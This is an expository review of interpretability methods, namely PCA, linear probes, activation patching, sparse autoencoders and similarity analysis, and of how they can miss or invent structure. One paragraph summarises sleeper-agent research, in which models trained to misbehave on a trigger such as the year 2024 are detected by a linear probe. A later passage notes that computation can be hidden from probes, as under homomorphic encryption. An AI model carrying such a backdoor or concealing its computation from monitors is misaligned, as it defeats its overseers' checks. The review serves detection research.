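# Limits of linear and correlational interpretability methods

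## What PCA, linear probes and activation patching measure

Engineers train a neural network on examples, but they don't write the procedure it ends up carrying out. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover this procedure from the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Principal component analysis (PCA), linear probes and activation patching are three of their standard tools. PCA shows how activations vary across inputs. A linear probe tests whether a simple formula can recover a known property from them. Activation patching changes some activations and records the effect on the output.

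PCA and probing are older than today's language models. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites Elman's 1991 use of PCA on a small network that processed sentences one word at a time, and a wave of probing studies between 2016 and 2019. Those studies found many kinds of information in network activations. Researchers still disagree about what can be concluded from the presence of that information.

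### Activations, components and the residual stream

For each input, a layer of a network produces a list of d numbers, called its activation. If d were 2, we could plot the activation as a point on paper. In a large language model, d is in the thousands, but points, distances and directions work the same way. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a word's gender or the position in a line.

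Most current work concerns transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running sum for each one, the residual stream. After layer n it equals

hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

where h₀ stands for the token itself, and aₖ and mₖ are what the attention heads and the MLP of layer k add. An attention head moves information between tokens: it gives each token it can draw on a weight, takes a weighted average of linear functions of their residual streams, and adds the result at the current position. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and computes

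m = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The W's are matrices, the b's are fixed offsets, and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry of σ(W₁h + b₁) is a neuron. Heads, MLP layers and neurons are all components, meaning parts that a researcher can intervene on. The formulas omit layer normalisation, a rescaling step that roughly multiplies the stream by a single number for any one input.

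### PCA: the directions of greatest spread

PCA starts from a collection of n activations h₁, …, hₙ, one per input, with average μ. The researcher computes their covariance matrix

C = (1/n) Σᵢ (hᵢ − μ)(hᵢ − μ)ᵀ

and finds its eigenvectors, the directions u for which Cu = λu. These are perpendicular to one another. The eigenvalue λ is the variance of the activations along u, so sorting by λ puts the direction of greatest spread first. If the variance is 9 along one direction and 0.5 along each of two others, the first component accounts for 90% of the total. A typical PCA plot shows only the coordinates u₁·(h − μ) and u₂·(h − μ) and discards the rest.

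PCA doesn't use labels, so it is a good way to look at activations before having a theory about them. It also doesn't use any information about the later layers. The eigenvalues depend on which inputs the researcher collected and how far apart their activations lie, but a later layer can give a large weight to a direction in which the activations hardly vary.

### Linear probes: fitting a formula to labels

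A probe needs a property chosen in advance. The researcher runs the network on labelled inputs, saves the activations from one layer, and leaves the network's parameters alone. The next step is to fit a vector w and a number b so that

ŷ = w·h + b

predicts the label. For a yes-or-no property, the probe answers yes when w·h + b is above zero, so the boundary between the two answers is a flat surface perpendicular to w. For a quantity such as a city's latitude, ŷ is itself the estimate. Accuracy on inputs held back from the fitting shows how well a linear formula recovers the property.

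A linear probe can sometimes separate two kinds of input remarkably well. Barez and colleagues describe 2024 work by MacDiarmid and others on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger, such as the year 2024, appears in the prompt. MacDiarmid and others took a handful of paired prompts in which an assistant answers yes or no to a question about doing something dangerous, and subtracted the average activation for one answer from the average for the other. None of the pairs needed to contain the trigger. Projecting new activations onto the resulting direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random triggered input had a more than 99% chance of scoring higher than a random untriggered one. That may be enough if the probe is only used to flag triggered inputs.

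### Activation patching: changing one run with another

PCA and probes leave the computation as it was. Activation patching interferes with it. Take two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and choose an output measure M, for instance the network's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". The researcher

1. runs the network on the Colosseum prompt and saves the activation of some component S;
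2. runs it on the Eiffel Tower prompt and records M;
3. runs the Eiffel Tower prompt again, overwrites S with the saved activation, and lets every later layer compute as usual;
4. subtracts the new value of M from the old one.

In symbols, the effect of S on the input x is

s(S, x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with S ← h̃))

where f is the network and h̃ the borrowed activation. If M falls from 5 to 1, the effect is 4. Replacing S with zeros or with its average over many inputs is a form of ablation. Researchers also patch in both directions between a normal prompt and a corrupted one (noising and denoising), and the answer can depend on what the rest of the network is doing at the time, an interaction effect.

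### Why expect straight directions?

A component of a network need not represent a single concept. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Many researchers therefore look for features along directions in activation space that need not line up with any neuron. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that features lie along such directions. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes two forms of it. The weak form holds that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, and the strong form holds that all or the vast majority are.

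The idea that features lie along directions is attractive partly because of the architecture. An attention head begins by multiplying the residual stream by fixed matrices. A neuron in the next MLP computes w·h + b, the same formula as a linear probe, before applying its nonlinearity. A feature that lies along a direction is therefore available to the next layer in a single step. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, trace this reasoning to Elhage and colleagues in 2022 and point out that it conflates two properties. The first is that the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, h = z₁a₁ + … + zₘaₘ, where zᵢ is the strength of feature i. The second is that a linear probe can recover each zᵢ from h.

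The gap between them opens under superposition, where the network stores more features than it has dimensions. The directions then have to overlap, and a probe bᵢ returns

bᵢ·h = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ)

The last sum is interference from all the other features. It stays small if only a few features are active at once and their directions are nearly perpendicular to the probe. Garg and colleagues proved that for m features, with at most k active at once, roughly k log(m/k) dimensions suffice if the decoder may be nonlinear. They also proved that linear probes need a number of dimensions that grows almost as fast as k², and that k² log m is always enough. Either way, the number of stored features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so superposition is at least feasible. It remains a hypothesis that large language models use it as heavily as the theory allows.

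Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo superposition without labels. An encoder turns the activation h into a long list z of mostly zero strengths, and a decoder D rebuilds h as a sum of directions from a large learned dictionary. Training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

which rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the total strength of the entries in z. (This λ is a setting that the researcher picks and has nothing to do with the eigenvalues of PCA.)

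Experiments support the weak hypothesis well. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists findings of linear representations for sentiment, truthfulness, refusal, the latitude and longitude of places, and many other concepts. Intervention results often match probe results. In steering, a researcher adds a multiple of a direction v to the activation h, giving h + αv, which can make a chatbot more or less likely to refuse requests. Steering with an SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made Claude 3 Sonnet write about the bridge. Labelled data also helps in finding directions for concepts. On AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, PCA did worse than most other methods, including SAEs, and simple probes beat SAEs at detection, according to Barez and colleagues.

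None of this establishes the strong form of the hypothesis. A single counterexample would refute it, and researchers have found several, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. Almost nothing could refute the weak form. Lee and colleagues object that finding a linear direction for gender in one model doesn't prove that there is one for another feature, or for gender in a later model. Yet much of the literature uses the hypothesis to justify probes, SAEs and steering. Lee and colleagues would prefer researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset for each claim.

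### XOR, the smallest case a line cannot separate

Linear methods have a hard limit that needs no large network to see. XOR ("exclusive or") is true when exactly one of two inputs is true:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ XOR x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a line separated the cases, so that w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive for the two true rows and zero or negative for the two false ones. The true rows give w₂ + b > 0 and w₁ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. The false rows give b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These two results contradict each other, so no line separates the cases.

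In 1969, Minsky and Papert worked out similar limits on what certain early networks could compute, and their results contributed to a temporary decline in neural-network research. One nonlinear unit is enough to compute XOR, since x₁ + x₂ − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals XOR for all four input pairs. An MLP layer can therefore compute XOR from x₁ and x₂, even though no linear probe could find it in an activation holding just those two values.

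Lee and colleagues report that in 2023 Nanda and others probed a model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a disc was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while linear probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99% in the fourth layer. The two labellings are related by XOR, since a disc is white when exactly one of the statements "it belongs to the player to move" and "Black is to move" is true. Someone who had tried only the colour probes might have concluded that the model did not represent the board linearly.

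### Presence, use and function

Suppose a probe predicts, from the activations of one layer, whether a chatbot will refuse a request. Reporting this as the discovery of "the refusal mechanism" would mean making three claims: that the layer contains information about refusal (presence), that the network uses this information to produce its answer (use), and that the information plays the role in the computation that the word "refusal" suggests (function).

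A successful probe is evidence that information is present in the activations, and so is a PCA plot in which refused and accepted requests form separate clusters. A plot without clusters is only weak evidence that the information is absent. Neither a successful probe nor a clustered plot is evidence that the model uses the information. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, gives an alternative explanation for the refusal example, in which an earlier layer may encode some other concept that influences both the activations under study and the refusal. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), by Hu, Jiang and colleagues, cites a 2018 experiment in which the category of a seen object could be decoded from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised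 it.

Researchers disagree about whether information that is present in a network but unused should be called a "representation". Harding proposed in 2023 that an activation pattern represents something for a task only if the system uses the information to perform that task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this ties every representation to a particular task and so loses generality. The dispute is partly about words, but it explains why two researchers can agree on a probe's accuracy and disagree about what the network "represents".

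Activation patching can provide evidence that a network uses a piece of information, at least for the inputs and replacement activations in the experiment. It can do so even where a linear probe fails, which Bau Lab's course notes *Auxiliary Models for Interpretability* treat as a sign that the network uses the information in a nonlinear or distributed form. A null patching result is weaker evidence that the network doesn't use the information, because a second copy elsewhere may keep the output steady.

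A component's function is harder to establish, because many different roles could produce the same change in output. Swapping an activation may alter the answer because the activation carried the instruction "refuse", because it carried the topic of the request, or because the network needs that component to produce fluent text of any kind. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation that a component supposedly performs and deriving predictions from it, including which quantities a perturbation should leave unchanged. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) recommends controls matched to the particular variable, since a change alone does not show that the labelled variable caused it.

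In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) applied such a control to attention heads in three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Zeroing five heads in one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, lowered the log-probability of correct answers to clock-time arithmetic by 1.875, a roughly 6.5-fold drop in probability. The largest drop in log-probability for any other question type was 0.486. A simple classifier could read task information from the selected heads, and restoring the leading head's normal activation over the prompt reversed 82% of the damage. Based on these results, the leading head could reasonably be called a time-arithmetic head.

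Quirke then tested whether the head's activation carried the instruction to add by moving it from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt, which should have made the sum more likely. The log-probability of the sum rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 with an activation from another subtraction prompt, which contained no addition. Quirke concludes that the head transports broad context from the prompt, not the operation itself. The full set of controls covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and a portable "add" signal may still exist in untested components or settings.

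## Why PCA can hide a feature that the network computes

PCA ranks directions by variance alone, so it can put a direction last even if the next layer gives that direction a large weight.

Suppose a layer's activation is h = (3s, t), where s and t are independent features that each equal +1 or −1 with equal probability. The variance is 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, so s accounts for 90% of the total. Now let the next layer compute

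y = (1/3)·(3s) + 1·t = s + t

Flipping either s or t changes y by 2. Keeping only the first principal component would retain 90% of the variance but lose half of what determines the output.

For principal components u₁, …, u_d with variances λ₁, …, λ_d, the variance of any readout w·h is

Var(w·h) = Σᵢ λᵢ (w·uᵢ)²

PCA measures the variances λᵢ but not the other factor, (w·uᵢ)², which depends on the later layer. In the example, this factor exactly cancels the difference in variance (9 × 1/9 = 1 × 1), so both directions contribute equally to the variance of y. The scale of a direction is also partly arbitrary. Dividing the first coordinate by 3 and multiplying its weight by 3 leaves y unchanged for every input, but PCA would then find equal variance in both directions.

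### An easy and a hard feature in one network

Training might never produce such a mismatch. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, looked for it in small networks that had to compute features the researchers had chosen themselves. One was an MLP with four hidden layers, which received a list of zeros and ones and gave two separate yes-or-no answers:

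f_easy = A

f_hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

The letters stand for different inputs, and the rest of the list was noise. The hard feature extends XOR to four inputs, so it is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The two features were statistically independent, and the trained network got both right on every held-out example.

The researchers then examined the penultimate layer, just before the outputs. From there the network treats both features in the same way, with one linear readout each. For each feature f they fitted a regression that predicts the activations from the feature's value, the reverse of a probe, and computed the share of variance it explains:

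R² = 1 − E‖Wf − h‖² / E‖h‖²

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up written for neuroscientists, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only around 5%.

A plot of the first two principal components showed two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. The hard feature was not visible in this plot and only appeared along the third component. When the researchers trained networks on two, three or four easy features alongside the hard one, each added easy feature moved the hard feature about one component later. In another test, they computed the network's outputs using only the top few components. With two components, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

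The network used the hard feature even though that feature accounted for little of the variance. The researchers steered the network along the difference between the activations predicted for "feature present" and "feature absent". Unless the push was extremely large, they could flip every answer about one feature without changing any answer about the other. Flipping the answers about the hard feature took a smaller push. Similarly, in the opening example, reversing s requires moving 6 units, while reversing t requires moving only 2.

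### Learning order and the many ways to compute XOR

Part of the gap comes from the order in which the network learned the features. It learned the easy feature almost immediately; a linear decoder could recover that feature with at least 98% accuracy from the penultimate layer of an untrained network. The easy feature's variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while accuracy on the hard feature was climbing. When Lampinen and colleagues reversed the order, training a network on the hard feature until it converged and only then adding the easy one, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated.

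The other cause is that a network can compute the same nonlinear feature in several ways that can't be converted into one another. For example, it can compute XOR of X and Y as "X or Y, but not both", with one hidden unit for OR and another for AND, or it can use one unit for "X without Y" and another for "Y without X". The first coding represents the inputs 01 and 10 identically but distinguishes 00 from 11, while the second represents 00 and 11 identically but distinguishes 01 from 10. Each loses a distinction that the other preserves, so no function, linear or otherwise, converts either into the other.

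This reduces the share of variance that XOR explains. If all four inputs are equally common, the value of XOR explains exactly one third of the variance across the two hidden units in either coding, even though both units only compute XOR. A linear feature whose value is stored directly in one unit would explain all of that unit's variance.

To allow for this, Lampinen and colleagues ran the regression again with a separate label for each possible pattern of the hard feature's inputs, 16 patterns for four inputs. Any function of those inputs is linear in these labels, so the regression picks up every coding that doesn't mix in other inputs. A large gap remained when the features were trained simultaneously. When they also trained the hard feature first, the gap vanished, and in some cases the hard feature's inputs explained slightly more variance than the easy feature. The combination explains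 the gap well, but some of the variance this regression counts may have nothing to do with computing the hard answer, because the hard feature's input patterns explained more variance than the easy feature even in an untrained network.

Besides difficulty, frequency and output order also affected how much variance a feature took up. A feature present in 10% of the training examples took up less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them. In transformers that output several features in sequence, the earlier ones generally took up more variance near the output.

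ResNets, image networks with a running sum similar to the residual stream, were an exception. They represented an object's shape more strongly than its colour, although they learned colour first. Adding distractor objects to the images and reducing the answers to two classes reversed this. Some MLPs trained with dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, also represented the hard feature slightly more strongly than the easy one. A researcher therefore can't correct a PCA plot by assuming that hard features are always represented more weakly. These were small networks on synthetic tasks, and the size of the effect may differ in larger ones.

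### Where the variance goes in language models

In large language models, variance can be concentrated for a reason unrelated to difficulty. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) projected activations in blocks 3 to 8 of GPT-2 onto their top principal components and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Dimensions kept | Variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
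| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 |

Salfati, who works at a company that develops AI compression, sums up the result as importance = variance × sensitivity. This matches the formula for Var(w·h) above, but it doesn't explain the table, because Salfati also found that GPT-2's average sensitivity was roughly the same in all 768 directions. With roughly equal sensitivity, the formula would make the high-variance directions the important ones.

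PCA can hide a feature that the network computes, probably because a few enormous values account for most of the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied these "massive activations", which occur in a few dimensions at a few token positions and can be almost independent of the text. In the middle layers of ten language models, the first principal component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance, and in GPT-2 it held 97%. A projection can therefore keep 95% of GPT-2's variance and still discard most of what distinguishes one ordinary word from another.

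The massive activations serve to draw attention towards particular tokens, and removing the weights that produce them can severely damage a model. A researcher who wants to see the rest of the activations can easily try dropping the first token of each text. This cut the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

Sparse autoencoders inherit the problem, because their training and their usual quality score both measure squared error, in which high-variance directions count most. If the first component holds a share v of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

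unexplained share outside the first component ≈ (total unexplained share) / (1 − v)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the multiplier was about 890. Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first principal component unexplained. Subtracting that component before training and adding it back afterwards reduced the unexplained variance by only about a third.

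### Comparing networks by their similarities

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is a method from neuroscience for comparing two systems whose units don't correspond, such as a brain region and a neural network. The researcher shows both systems the same n inputs and, for each system, records the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs in an n × n table. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* calls this table a representational dissimilarity matrix. The RSA score is the correlation between the two tables. As the review *Representational geometry* explains, the researcher doesn't have to work out which neuron in one system matches which unit in the other.

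However, distances depend on variance. In the opening example, two inputs that differ only in s lie 6 apart, two that differ only in t lie 2 apart, and two that differ in both lie about 6.3 apart. The table of these distances has a correlation above 0.99 with the table for a network that stores only 3s, and −0.44 with the table for a network that stores only t. Yet the output s + t depends equally on both features.

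Trained networks gave the same kind of result. Lampinen and colleagues compared MLPs that computed both an easy and a hard feature with MLPs that computed only one of them. The two-feature networks looked very similar to the easy-only networks and very different from the hard-only ones. Networks trained on the same hard feature did not look particularly similar to each other. Networks trained to compute several features, all of them hard, were less similar to others trained on exactly the same tasks than to networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs.

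If one network uses the first coding of XOR and another uses the second, the RSA correlation between their hidden layers is −0.79, although both compute XOR without error. A low RSA score is therefore poor evidence that two networks compute different functions, and a high score may come from easy features that they share.

### How far geometry and function can come apart

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied how much a network's hidden activations can vary while it performs the same task. They started with the simplest case, a network that computes y = W₂W₁x with no nonlinearity. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activation h to Qh and leaves every output unchanged. The rescaling by 3 in the opening example is one such change. Braun and colleagues derived the full set of weights that solve a given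 task as well as possible, and proved that it allows almost any arrangement of hidden activations. For example, they chose weights that arranged the activations in the shape of an elephant. They also reshaped the activations of a nonlinear digit classifier into a picture of two elephants without changing any of its predicted labels on the training set.

Training favors some of these solutions over others, though. Braun and colleagues also proved that the training data fully determine the similarity matrix of the solutions most robust to small random errors in the weights. RSA is reliable for comparing these solutions with each other. Neither good performance on new data nor robustness to input noise constrains the similarity matrix in this way.

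In theory, PCA can rank directions correctly by how much they contribute to the output. When the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the solution with the smallest weights reads out a direction of variance λ with weight √λ, so that direction contributes λ² to the variance of the output. Gradient descent often tends towards solutions with small weights, which may be why plots of the top components are so often informative. However, this result covers only linear networks, and the tenfold gap between the easy and hard features arose in nonlinear networks trained with gradient descent.

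Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, as an example of the opposite extreme. In a simple version, someone adds a secret number k₁ to 7 and another secret number k₂ to 5. A computer that receives only the disguised numbers can add them, and anyone who knows the secrets can subtract k₁ + k₂ from the total to get 12. Full schemes can carry out any combination of additions and multiplications. Every intermediate result corresponds to a step of the ordinary calculation, but the correspondence is highly nonlinear and designed to be as hard as possible to find without the key. PCA, linear probes and RSA would be useless on such a system, even though its computation is orderly.

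The example proves that a system can compute with features it does not store in any readable form. It is not evidence that trained networks do this, and Lampinen and colleagues point out that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses. They suggest that similar practical limits lead brains and neural networks to use simpler formats. A network with a fixed number of layers has little capacity left over for making its intermediate results hard to read. Separately trained systems also often develop similar representations, which would be surprising if the format were arbitrary, though part of that similarity may only reflect the easy features that dominate in all of them.

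### Objections and replies

The easy and hard features really do differ, and variance has real effects, so one might object to the word "bias". Variance determines how large a disturbance must be to change an answer, and it also affects later learning. When Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the MLP's activations, with a label that both features predicted equally well, the classifiers relied more on the easy feature whenever the two were highly predictive. They replied in 2025 that the bias that concerns them is in the researcher's conclusions. This seems right, because variance doesn't measure how much each feature matters to the answers the network already gives.

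Better metrics are the more practical suggestion, but the RSA results barely changed when Lampinen and colleagues replaced Euclidean distance with cosine distance, which is less directly tied to variance. Giving all directions equal weight would mostly amplify noise, because the MLP has only two outputs and all but two dimensions of its penultimate layer are irrelevant to its behaviour.

The choice of similarity metric still matters. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started from random data and adjusted it to maximize its similarity to recordings from monkeys, as measured by a given metric. The score for centered kernel alignment (CKA), a close relative of RSA, could come near its maximum while the data still lacked information about the monkeys' task. Angular Procrustes, which rotates one set of activations to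 fit the other, registered low-variance directions much earlier.

*Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) splits the similarity matrix into separate dimensions before testing any of them. In simulations, this method detected low-variance dimensions that RSA usually missed. It did less well when the dimensions were diffuse and overlapping, which could be a problem for a feature with several codings. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compares only the part of the activations that bears on a decision. It decodes a score for each choice between two classes and correlates the scores across systems. This avoids irrelevant variance, but the researcher has to know which decision to decode.

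Causal experiments can also miss a feature that the network computes. They test whether changing a direction changes the answer, regardless of the direction's variance, and Lampinen and colleagues agree that they give stronger evidence. But researchers have to choose what to intervene on, and they usually do so with PCA, regression or clustering. In the MLP, someone guided by the first plot would intervene on the easy feature, find that it controls an answer as expected, and never look for the hard one. A strong intervention can also mask a second mechanism that normally contributes to the same output, so that the first appears to be the only one.

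This argument applies mainly to interventions along a chosen direction. Patching a whole layer moves the faint signals along with the strong ones but doesn't reveal what those signals are. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a full description of the system's behaviour and asking which parts of the representation account for each piece of it. In the MLP, this would immediately show that the easy feature doesn't explain the second output, since it has no effect on that output. Listing everything the system does is much harder for a language model or an animal.

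## Shapes in PCA plots that come from the method or the data

PCA can leave out a feature that a network computes, and it can also produce a regular curve that no mechanism in the system generates. Such curves appear when the points have an order, such as steps in time, and points close together in that order are more alike than points far apart. The curves look so orderly that they are easy to overinterpret.

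### The random walk

Researchers sometimes visualise training by saving a network's parameters after every step and running PCA on the saved copies. Most of the variance tends to fall on the first two components. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what the same plot looks like for a point that wanders at random:

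xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ

Each ξₜ is an independent random step with average zero. Suppose that the steps have an average squared length of 1 and that the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps. The steps are then nearly perpendicular to one another, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖xₜ − xₛ‖² ≈ |t − s|

The distance between two positions depends only on the time between them. PCA needs nothing more to produce a curve, because it can compute its coordinates from the table of inner products between positions, XXᵀ. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein wrote the walk as SX = R, where the rows of X are the positions, the rows of R are the steps, and S subtracts from each position the one before it. Nearly perpendicular steps mean that RRᵀ ≈ I, and therefore XXᵀ ≈ (SᵀS)⁻¹. Away from the ends of the walk, SᵀS turns a sequence u into 2uₜ − uₜ₋₁ − uₜ₊₁, and a cosine wave comes out of this operation as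 a multiple of itself:

2cos(ωt) − cos(ω(t−1)) − cos(ω(t+1)) = 2(1 − cos ω)·cos(ωt)

So the eigenvectors are waves. In a long walk of n steps, the position along the k-th principal component follows

cos(πkt/n)

with a height proportional to 1/k. The component's share of the variance is 6/(π²k²), or about 61% for the first component and 15% for the second.

The first component follows c = cos(πt/n), and the second follows cos(2πt/n) = 2c² − 1. The second is therefore a quadratic function of the first, and plotting one against the other gives an arc. The third component, 4c³ − 3c, gives an S-shape when plotted against the first. Curves whose coordinates are both such waves are called Lissajous curves. Nothing happened to the walk halfway through, where the arc appears to turn. Every step went in a new direction, so the motion was not roughly two-dimensional, even though two components held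 76% of the variance. A simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula closely.

Unlike a random walk, training has a direction. If a constant drift is added to the walk, it dominates the first principal component, and the remaining components still look like those of a random walk. A pull towards a minimum changes the variance of each component, but the projections onto the components are still cosine waves. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained a linear model and the image network ResNet-50, the variances resembled those of a random walk with drift. An arc in a PCA plot of training is therefore poor evidence that the network passed through two phases.

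A circle can arise in the same way. If the walk has to end where it began, each frequency gets both a cosine and a sine with equal variance, and the first two components trace a circle.

### Phantom oscillations

Neuroscientists often see waves or rotations when they use PCA to plot recordings from many neurons. Shinn (2023, *PNAS*) described how such "phantom oscillations" can appear when the data contain no oscillation. In a commentary on Shinn's work, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording write that they arise when signals vary smoothly over time or space, or when signals are shifted copies of one another. Smoothness produces them much as it does in the random walk, because neighbouring moments resemble each other.

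The effect of shifts needs a separate explanation, and *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* has a short derivation. Suppose that every neuron i responds with the same bell-shaped signal z(t), scaled by aᵢ. The activity then lies along a single direction and PCA finds one component. If each neuron's response is also shifted by a small time τᵢ, as can happen when experimenters combine recordings from different sessions, then

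yᵢ(t) = aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

The extra term adds a second direction, along which the activity follows the slope of the bell. Larger shifts add further derivatives. In *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, simulated neurons with identical bell curves and random delays traced a horseshoe in the plane of the first two components. Someone who saw only the plot might explain it with a two-dimensional dynamical system.

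Dyer and Kording also warn that very different data can have identical principal components. They illustrate this with a single cloud of points, a mixture of clouds, and a line drawing of a dinosaur.

### Null models and other checks

A null model generates data that lack the proposed mechanism but keep the other properties that could produce the shape, and choosing those properties is the hard part. *Sleep reveals dynamics integrating and segregating movement and stimulus representations in V1* fitted components to part of its recordings, measured the variance of held-out recordings along them, and repeated the measurement 10,000 times with the identities of the cells shuffled. This is a good test of whether a component reflects a pattern shared between cells, but it doesn't test for phantom oscillations. A random walk would pass if the held-out moments lay between the fitted ones, because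 its held-out positions would fall on the same arc as the fitted ones and the shuffled positions would not.

Ruling out smoothness as the explanation requires comparison data as smooth as the real data. The reaching study used a stricter comparison of this general kind, with shuffled activity whose covariance matched the original's. For a curve in a network's activations, a simple option would be random walks with the same number of points and the same typical distance between neighbours. If the random walks produce similar arcs that account for similar shares of variance, the plot is evidence of an order among the activations but not of any particular mechanism.

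Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *From Neurons to Neutrons* with a network that predicted properties of atomic nuclei from their numbers of protons and neutrons. PCA arranged the network's vectors for these numbers along a helix. In phantom oscillations, each component has its own frequency, and lower frequencies explain more variance. The network's components had structure beyond this, including a split between even and odd numbers that fits how protons and neutrons tend to form pairs. The helix also appeared only when the network learned to predict binding energy, the energy that holds a nucleus together.

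Kitouni and colleagues then tested the network itself in two ways. First, they set all but the top few principal components to zero, and the network kept most of its accuracy. This is weak evidence for the helix, because the top components of any smooth curve encode position along it, and the network could use that position whatever the curve's overall shape. Second, they changed the parameters of a fitted helix, which gave better evidence that the shape matters to the output. Stretching the helix shifted the predicted binding energies by a constant, and widening it sharpened the downward arcs in the predictions.

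### A circle from word statistics

Language models arrange the twelve months in a circle, in calendar order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circle to the text on which the models train. They start with word embeddings, a simpler technique that gives each word one fixed vector. Let Pᵢⱼ be how often words i and j occur near each other, and Pᵢ how often word i occurs at all. The quantity

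Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)) ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

is positive if the two words occur together more often than chance would predict. Embedding algorithms such as word2vec approximately choose vectors whose inner products wᵢ·wⱼ reproduce M. With d dimensions available, they use the d leading eigenvectors of M, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

Now suppose that M for two months depends only on the interval between them, so that March and May are related in the same way as October and December. Each row of the 12 × 12 table is then the row above it shifted by one place, with the last entry moved to the front. Mathematicians call such a table circulant. For any circulant table with entries C(i − j) that are the same forwards and backwards,

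Σⱼ C(i − j) cos(2πkj/12) = λₖ cos(2πki/12)

and the same holds for sines, with the same λₖ. Up to a constant factor, month i therefore has the coordinates

√λ₁ cos(2πi/12), √λ₁ sin(2πi/12), √λ₂ cos(4πi/12), √λ₂ sin(4πi/12), …

The first two place the months on a circle. Karkada and colleagues found that in real text, C falls roughly exponentially with the interval. This gives the slowest waves the largest eigenvalues, so the circle appears in the first principal components.

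For example, let M be a table for the four seasons, with 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. The dot products of the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) reproduce every entry, and these vectors are four equally spaced points on a circle.

Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. The mathematics is close to that of the random walk. In a walk with a steady pull towards one point, the similarity between two positions also decays exponentially with the interval between them, and PCA produces Lissajous curves in both cases. But the order of the years is a real property of the text. The theory also explains why linear probes can recover dates, since a weighted sum of the waves can approximate a straight line, and the approximation improves as the probe includes more waves.

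These predictions fitted embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The theory gave the right frequencies and relative sizes of the waves, though usually not their absolute scale. The curve for historical years departed from the theory with kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers heavily. For US states, Gemma's leading component mostly separated two-token names, such as "New York", from the others, and Karkada and colleagues left it out of the comparison.

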